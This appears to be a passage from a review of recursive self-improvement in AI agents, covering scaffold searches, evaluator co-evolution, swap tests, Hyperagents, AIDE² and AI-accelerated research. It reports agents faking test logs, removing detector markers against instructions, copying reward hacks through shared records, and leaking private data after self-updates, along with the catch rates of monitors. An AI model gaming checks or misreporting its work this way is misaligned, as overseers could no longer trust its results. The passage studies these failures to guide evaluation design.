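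ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens and ΔS is the gain in score. Suppose β₀ allows a 10% increase and β₁ allows another 5% per point gained. A variant that gains four points may then use up to 30% more tokens. Finally, the search marks components for deletion if they have not produced a gain for some time.

In the main experiment, the search evolved a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. Xia and colleagues then tested it on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three different benchmarks of office and professional work.

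| Search | Tasks used for selection | Other tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Limits on selection only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| All limits (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

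Removing the limits raised the score on the selection tasks by 2.3 points and lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 3.3. This is cleaner evidence of overfitting than the comparison with ELITE, because the two searches differ only in their limits. Four rival methods showed a similar pattern. All four beat RRSI on the selection tasks, but they averaged between 38.0 and 40.6 on the other benchmarks, and two scored below the initial agent.

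The four searches in the table scored within half a point of each other on the 40 unused legal tasks. The usual precaution, testing on fresh tasks from the same benchmark, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

A language model graded the legal tasks, so a scaffold might have scored well by writing in a style the grader liked. Xia and colleagues ruled this out for a separate search on engineering design, which simulators graded. That search gained 4.9 points on its own benchmark and 4.3 on another. The coding gains carried over less well. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score rose by 14.1 points on the benchmark used for selection but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Limits of this kind seem to reduce overfitting, but a large gain on one benchmark can still be a small gain on another.

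### Gaming the score

A variant that games the score can be worse than one that fits the benchmark, because it may not even solve the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public account of the project, describes an agent that wrote a log showing that it had tested its code and that every test had passed, although it had run none. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its untested code as tested. Such logs can also mislead the search, because the model that chose each improvement worked from them.

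The researchers then gave the search a new score that measured how often agents invented the output of their tools, and told it to make this happen less often. Many of the resulting variants did, but others removed the markers the detector relied on, although the instructions forbade this. One of these got a perfect score. Sakana AI noticed because the archive records every change along with its parent, so reviewers could see in the code that the markers were gone.

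More testing doesn't correct this kind of error and can make the search more likely to keep the worse variant. Suppose one variant solves 55% of tasks and is scored correctly, while another solves 40% but gets credit for 70% by cheating. With 20 tasks each, the first variant still gets the higher score about one time in eight, by luck. With 500 tasks each, it almost never does.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents to report such a problem, not work around it. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The table combines several experiments with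 one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

In the experiment where Vaid checked for copied code, every agent that cheated had written its own version of the cheat, so a search for duplicate code would not have found them. Much of the effect seems to come from the label "accepted", which marks the cheat as something the team allows. Stating in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted had a similar effect. Among lone agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated with that statement in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

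The timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent posted one about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Anthropic model, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

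These agents didn't modify themselves, so applying the results to evolutionary search takes some inference. But an archive is a record of accepted work, so it is reasonable to worry that cheats could spread through it. In a search with separate lineages, a cheat passes from parent to child and stays in its own branch. If variants can read the records of other lineages, as in the group search by Weng and colleagues, the cheat can reach every branch, and a varied archive no longer protects against it. Shared logs of failed trials are risky too, because about a third of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected. Deleting rejected cheats from the record may work better than labelling them, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

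This can happen without anyone planting the cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent at Google DeepMind found a way to make a proof checker accept false proofs, and that the method spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

Clean restarts seem to limit the spread of cheating. When Vaid's agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An evolutionary search that starts every task in a new sandbox already has this advantage, unless the cheat is in the variant's code.

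### Tasks without an automatic check

Programs can check whether code passes a test but not whether a scientific paper is good, so a search for a better paper-writing agent needs another AI agent as a reviewer. If the reviewer never changes, the writers learn to write what it accepts. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the final writer's papers. That reviewer agreed with human decisions on real papers only 78% of the time, so the perfect score was weak evidence that the papers were good.

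The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the variants. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, including its lineage estimates, and divides the run into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one reviewer grades every paper and does not change.
2. Meanwhile, the search evolves new reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of real papers for which it has human decisions to accept or reject.
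3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best result on that set takes over.
4. The search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and regrades old variants only when it needs them.

Deleting the scores removes the advantage of papers that a lenient reviewer accepted. In a run without this step, the search kept returning to the same variants and stopped replacing its reviewers. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, which limits regrading to twice the evaluation budget.

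The human decisions are meant to stop reviewers and writers from drifting together towards a standard that nobody else shares. Let Q(e) be the share of those decisions that evaluator *e* matches over the whole reference set. If every estimate of Q is within η of the true value, choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate guarantees

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

because each of the two estimates can be wrong by at most η. With η at three points, an evaluator that matches 80% of decisions could at worst give way to one that matches 74%.

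This guarantee covers only the reference set, which consists of human-written papers. In the search, the reviewer judges AI-written papers, and it can be biased on those even if it is accurate on human-written ones. One evolved reviewer matched 88% of human decisions but accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind of paper, but its agreement with human decisions fell to 80%. The equal acceptance rates don't prove that the reviewer is fair, because the method treats every collected paper as deserving rejection, and some may have been good.

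The writers that evolved with changing reviewers seemed to improve. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of their papers, compared with 21.8% for writers that evolved with a fixed reviewer at about the same cost. Excluding the one panel reviewer that came from the same search, the rates were 42% and 26%. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so the writers may have learned something that appeals to AI reviewers in general.

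The same system also evolved agents that write mathematical proofs, along with agents that grade them. Iacob and colleagues gave the proofs for 20 olympiad problems to three graders.

| Source of the proofs | Full marks from its own search's grader | Full marks from two other graders |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | 12 of 20 | 8 and 9 of 20 |
| A human-designed system | – | 11 of 20 from each |

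The grader that evolved with the prover gave it higher scores than the other graders did. It also gave the human-designed system full marks on 11 problems, so it was not simply lenient. The evolved grader agreed best with human grades on a separate test, so it may have graded good proofs correctly where the others misjudged them, or the prover may have learned what that grader rewards. Only human graders could settle which explanation is right, and even then 20 problems would be a small sample.

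On coding tasks, an evolved code reviewer can provide a second check alongside the automatic tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, a search with such a reviewer produced an agent that solved 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without one, a difference of only two tasks.

### Behavior that nobody scored

Even an accurate evaluator can fail to measure something important. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a personal assistant that could update its own instructions, memory procedures or tools after each job. The assistant worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It got feedback on whether it had completed its jobs but none on whether it had handled private information properly. After five jobs, the researchers stopped the updates and gave it five more that tested its safety.

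The updates made the assistant more capable but less safe. Across three base models, it completed 47.2% of the later jobs, compared with 35.7% for a copy that had never updated itself. It also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the unchanged copy never did. Typically, the assistant had started applying a rule that was useful in one job to every job. For example, an assistant that had learned to give complete answers might later send personal details to someone who didn't need them.

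The comparison of 43.9% with zero exaggerates the effect, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the updated assistant would fail and the unchanged copy would pass. Across all the versions of the tests they tried, the updated assistant failed 32% and the unchanged copy 24%. That difference of eight percentage points is a better guide to what the updates did, although neither figure is an everyday failure rate, since the tests came from a search for failures.

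The assistant made one update at a time, with no competing variants. An evolutionary search that scored only completed jobs could do worse, because it would select the variants with the most useful and least careful rules.

### Comparing the remedies

Hidden tests are the simplest protection against variants that contain the expected answers. Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it passes tests that the agent can't see. The Red Queen Gödel Machine divides its tasks into three sets. The proposer sees results from one set, selection uses another, and the researchers save the third to test the final agents. But each time a search uses a hidden set to select a variant, a little information about that set still leaks into the search. RRSI's legal tasks also show that a hidden set from the same benchmark may not reveal overfitting, so the final set should include tasks from a different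 benchmark.

An evaluator that the variants couldn't edit would have protected the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers, as long as the markers were part of the evaluator and not the agent's own code. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, an unchangeable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. Protecting the evaluator prevents tampering, but not all cheating. Vaid's agents could pass the faulty test without changing it, by writing code that returned the expected answer.

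Using several criteria helps account for behavior that a single score leaves out, but how much it helps depends on how the search combines them. Suppose a variant's job completion rate rises by 12 percentage points, but the share of jobs in which it behaves safely falls by 8. A search that averages the two measures would keep the variant, because its average rises by two points. A minimum standard for each measure would reject it. Xia and colleagues use separate requirements of this kind, so a high score can't make up for a change that contains benchmark answers. However, each requirement also rejects some good variants. If a good variant has a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent requirements, it has only a 66% chance of meeting them all.

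Reviewing the changes can catch problems that don't show up in any of the scores, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. People can't read every change in a large search, but they may only need to read the ones that led to the best agent. In the rerun by Weng and colleagues, the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine drew on only nine earlier agents, so a reviewer would have about nine changes to read.

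Checking only at the end is risky, though, since a cheat may have misdirected the search for most of its budget by then. An AI reviewer could check each variant before it enters the archive. Vaid's reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, all of them on problems with a single known flaw. Das and colleagues tried a monitor that read the assistant's reasoning before the assistant acted. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and raised a false alarm on 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. In one case, an update meant that private details were removed only if the assistant requested it, instead of automatically, and a code reviewer could mistake that change for an ordinary convenience.

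## Whether each round makes the next one more productive

Improvement compounds only if later proposers achieve more gain with the same resources than earlier ones did. A genuine rise in score every round shows that the system is improving, but not that it is getting better at improving itself, because a proposer that never changes can produce the same rise by finding one useful edit after another.

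*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five claims that a paper on self-improvement can make, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | A gain on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader |
| Gains accumulate | A held-out score after every round |
| The result is repeatable | At least two independent reruns of the whole loop |
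| The improver has become better | Old and new improvers compared from the same start on the same budget |
| Improvement compounds | The same comparison made repeatedly, with a growing advantage and the full cost counted |

Most published evidence concerns the first row. The audit by Chen and colleagues covers 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the system on tasks not used in selection, but only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and four of them compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting point and budget.

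### A model of gain per round

The gain in a round depends on how skilled the proposer is and on how hard the remaining gains are to find. The simplest way to write this is

gₖ = g₁ · sₖ/hₖ

where gₖ is the gain in round k, sₖ is the proposer's skill and hₖ is the difficulty, both equal to 1 in the first round. Suppose each point of progress multiplies skill by 1 + a and difficulty by 1 + b. After G points of progress, the next round yields

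g = g₁ · ((1 + a)/(1 + b))ᴳ

Each round is more productive than the last if a is larger than b, and less productive if a is smaller. In the table, the first gain is four points on a scale with no maximum, and every round uses the same resources.

| Round | Gain if a = 5%, b = 3% | Gain if a = 3%, b = 5% | Gain if the proposer is fixed, b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
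| 5 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Total after ten rounds | 66.6 | 30.3 | 23.0 |

With a = 5%, progress accelerates. With a = 3%, it levels off, even though the proposer improves in every round. By round 10, this proposer is 2.3 times as skilled as the original, but it gains little more than half as much as the original did in round 1. This search is hard to distinguish from one with a fixed proposer by the scores alone, since both curves flatten.

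Rising costs can also cancel an acceleration. If each round in the accelerating case cost 15% more than the one before, round 10 would cost 3.5 times as much as round 1. Its gain of 11.5 points would then work out to 3.3 points for the same money that gained 4 points in round 1.

### Same start, same budget

The decisive test is to give the old proposer and the improved one copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce on held-out tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. In the levelling-off example, both proposers would receive the system as it stood before round 10. The improved one would gain 2.3 points and the original 1.0, a difference in skill that can't be seen in the flattening curve.

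The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier is weaker evidence on this point, because after a few rounds the two runs are editing different agents. One may have reached an agent that is easier to improve.

A swap test is expensive because each data point requires a whole search. Ten searches for each of two proposers would have cost $440,000 at the price of the original Darwin Gödel Machine run. They would cost $900 at the price of its cheapest 2026 rerun, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip the test for scaffolds of that kind.

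*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a positive result from a swap test. Starting from a system that had already been through one term of improvement, the original improver added 4.9 points on average and a rewritten improver added 7.2, with the same budget and the same hidden test data. This is one comparison on one system, but it is the right kind of evidence. The paper also tracks five terms and describes the result as compounding, although the gain per term still shrinks. It interprets rewriting the improver as giving "a later plateau and a higher ceiling", which matches the levelling-off column better than the accelerating one.

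*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* used a similar design in its robot experiments, but did not prove that the new method was better. Each candidate method drove two short improvement runs from the original scaffold, and the researchers pooled 144 test attempts for each method. Ordinary improvement of this robot reached a plateau after one or two accepted changes, so a better method would have had little room to outperform it.

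### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed step to choose each improvement and relied on the agent's coding skill to carry it out, so an agent that writes poetry would not get better at editing its own code by writing better poems. *Hyperagents* removes the fixed step. Jenny Zhang, the lead author of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and colleagues at Meta and several universities first posted the paper in March 2026 and revised it in November.

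A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent, which is the proposer, can change any of the code, including its own. Both start out simple. The task agent makes one call to the base model, and the meta agent has a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier variants and the number of rounds left. The base model and the tests never change, and in the main experiments neither does the rule for choosing parents.

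The researchers used four kinds of task:

- In coding, agents solved Polyglot exercises.
- In paper review, they predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper.
- In robotics, they wrote the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.
- In mathematics grading, they marked solutions to olympiad problems. The researchers kept this domain back for the transfer tests.

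On coding, the search did about as well as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine. Its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark over five runs rose by 18 points, from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with 16.5 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Paper review and robotics shared one search of 100 rounds. The next table gives their median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

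| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Same, with the proposer fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Same, without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
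| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros in the paper review column exaggerate the differences. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Judging by a log from one run, the conference had accepted about half of the papers, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5, and the gain in judgment is closer to 20 points than to 71. Screening exaggerated the differences further, because an agent that failed a small first test in either domain got zero for the remaining tasks in both.

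So the fixed proposer fell short mainly because it didn't repair the output format in 100 rounds. The robotics result is more informative because the fixed proposer did make progress there, and the full system still did clearly better. The full system's agents also nearly always found that a jumping robot gets higher than one standing tall, which agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often missed. The full system's overall advantage over that hand-adapted version was not statistically significant in either domain. The evolved proposer roughly matched the one researchers had tailored to the job, so it could save them the work of tailoring one.

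The transfer experiment comes closest to a swap test. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their proposers, and used those proposers to improve a mathematics grader for 50 rounds. They also transferred the two halves of the hyperagents separately to find out which part mattered.

| Part carried over from the earlier search | Gain in test score after 50 rounds |
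|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Proposer | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The starting grader and the number of rounds were the same whether only the proposer was carried over or nothing was, so the 62-point gain must come from the proposer. Proposers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain in a similar test. These results are good evidence that a search can produce a better proposer, and that the proposer's skill can carry over to a job it has never seen. However, an evolved proposer may do more work in each round, so the token budgets may not have matched.

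The evolved proposers had added tools to track the search. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether recent variants were doing better than older ones. Another stored notes for later proposers. One note recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and that generation 64 was better balanced, and it included a plan to combine the two. A later note attributed a drop in accuracy to an overcorrection in generation 65.

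The starting point limits what the transfer result can prove. The initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so the original proposer again failed at a repair that any competent programmer could make. The head start had almost disappeared when the researchers let the proposers keep evolving for 200 rounds. Searches that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference well within the noise.

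Gains were also much smaller from a good starting point. The researchers combined a transferred proposer with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, and ran the search for another 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the average error in the marks fell only from 0.178 to 0.175. In the model's terms, difficulty had risen along with skill.

*Hyperagents* states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", because the tasks, base model, evaluation and parent selection all stayed fixed. It does suggest that improvements could accumulate across runs, but the 200-round comparison provides little support for this.

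### AIDE²

According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, announced AIDE² on July 14, 2026, and called it the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. The full paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed in September and makes a narrower claim that covers the scaffold but not the model.

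The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed dollar budget that covers its tokens and the cost of running its programs. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the search keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on a varied set of research tasks. The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but selection uses separate, hidden data.

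The first research agent was a simplified version of AIDE. The agent doing the rewriting was Weco's production system, which its engineers had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven set a new best. The score on the selection tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-engineered agent. Two more complete runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. Five of the main run's seven accepted rewrites came in the first 50 steps, so the pace did not pick up. There was no reason to expect a speedup, because the production agent did all the rewriting and never changed. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits. Under the stricter definition, which requires the improver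 itself to improve, the eight-day run was ordinary self-improvement with a fixed proposer.

The search was impressive as ordinary self-improvement. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. But the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so later versions were not better at everything.

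Many of the changes dealt with problems that agent developers know well. The initial agent always built on its best solution and put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent switches between five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a new strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which makes its prompts up to 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for further attempts.

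The researchers tested for false gains by having the agents speed up GPU kernels. Each agent could measure its kernel running alone, and the researchers then put the same kernel into a real training program to check whether it was still faster. They judged 55% of the initial agent's results to be reward hacking, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered one. Each agent had only 38 results, so the final agent had nine fewer cases of reward hacking than the initial agent and three fewer than the human-engineered one. The improvement over the initial agent is more convincing.

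The outer loop can also produce false gains, because a lucky score can make a worse agent the new starting point. Some accepted code did nothing. The final agent has a rule that penalizes suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

They then tested the recursive claim directly, with what they call an ignition test. The agent from step 47 took over the outer loop and tried to improve a copy of itself for 50 steps. For comparison, the production agent did the same from the same starting point. Over three runs each, the average score was 0.780 with the evolved agent running the loop and 0.782 with the production agent.

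The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, against about 40 for its rival. That difference would save a lot of compute if it held up, but three runs are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The final scores may also be a poor measure of skill. The original run ended at 0.778, almost the same as both arms of the test, so all three may have been near the highest score this model can reach on these tasks. More runs, each stopped after 15 or 20 steps, would give better evidence of which agent is the better proposer.

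### Where a search runs out of room

The base model is one limit, because a scaffold can only use abilities the model already has. The model also has to be good enough to write useful edits. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP, an earlier program that improved other programs and was then run on its own code. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The paper also cites evidence that automatically evolved scaffolds don't consistently beat giving the model more attempts, when both get the same feedback and computing budget.

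A search can raise this ceiling by improving the model, but the feedback so far is weak. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Halving it would take 69 successive savings of that size, and the easiest ones are found first.

Benchmarks impose another limit because they can make a productive search look unproductive. Suppose an edit raises the odds of solving a task by half. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks will then solve 60%, but one that solves 95% will reach only 96.6%, or about one more task in 60. As scores approach 100%, gains measured in points will shrink even if the proposer's edits are just as good. The problem is getting worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

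The parts of the search that stay fixed can also limit how much each round helps the next. Hyperagents can rewrite their proposer but not the process that tests them, and AIDE² always builds on the agent with the best score so far. If a benchmark score is a poor guide to how well an agent's descendants will do, as Wang and colleagues argue, AIDE²'s rule doesn't select for better proposers and may discard them. Some searches also slow down by design. RRSI, for example, allows fewer edits per variant in later rounds. Of the fixed parts, the evaluator is the riskiest to let a system edit, because the system could then game its own tests.

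### AI research as a larger loop

AI companies run a looser version of this loop. Their researchers use AI agents to develop the next model, which then powers better agents. People still make many of the decisions, but the main limit on scaffold searches, a fixed base model, doesn't apply.

The best outside evidence comes from a METR team that studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, as summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration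 in the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, and some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubled pace is also a different thing from compounding. AI could make research twice as fast once and leave it there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument for expecting more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If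 both matter equally,

speed of research ∝ L^0.5 · C^0.5

and with C unchanged, a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is that AI makes researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff gave informally. If better models keep raising that number, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

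This is the earlier model at the scale of a company, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody has measured how fast difficulty rises relative to skill. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiments are a further constraint. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that computing power. Tadepalli uses exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. If both grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the resulting acceleration, which would cut METR's 80% to 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, the loop can accelerate only as fast as companies can add chips.

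The companies' statements suggest acceleration, but most of their figures measure how much they use AI, not what they get from it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. In September, on what the software developer Willison (2026) called "RSI day at OpenAI", the company described how coding agents had changed its researchers' work, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed self-improvement in an essay.

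Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to Cotra, who thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

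Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI researchers in the top 10% for AI use went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. By August, Claude was leading more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure measures spending, so on its own it doesn't show the gain per dollar.

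Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and it can find out by experiment. Many advances have come from persistence and combining known ideas. Researchers knew about attention before 2017, for instance, and a friend of Patel's who is an AI researcher thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

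Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They doubt that success on tasks with a clear answer carries over to open-ended research, and they see the gap between the two widening. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They also think people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects on society. In medicine, for example, a drug that AI designs in a day still needs years of clinical trials unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test it.

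Patel and Kapoor's group could both be right about their main subjects, since AI research might speed up a great deal while hospitals change slowly. But they disagree about research itself. The rejected papers are weaker evidence against Patel's shortest timelines than they might seem, because a company can use a better training recipe even if nobody could write a good paper about it. The company still has to test the recipe at full scale, which takes chips and weeks of training however quickly an agent can think of the next idea.
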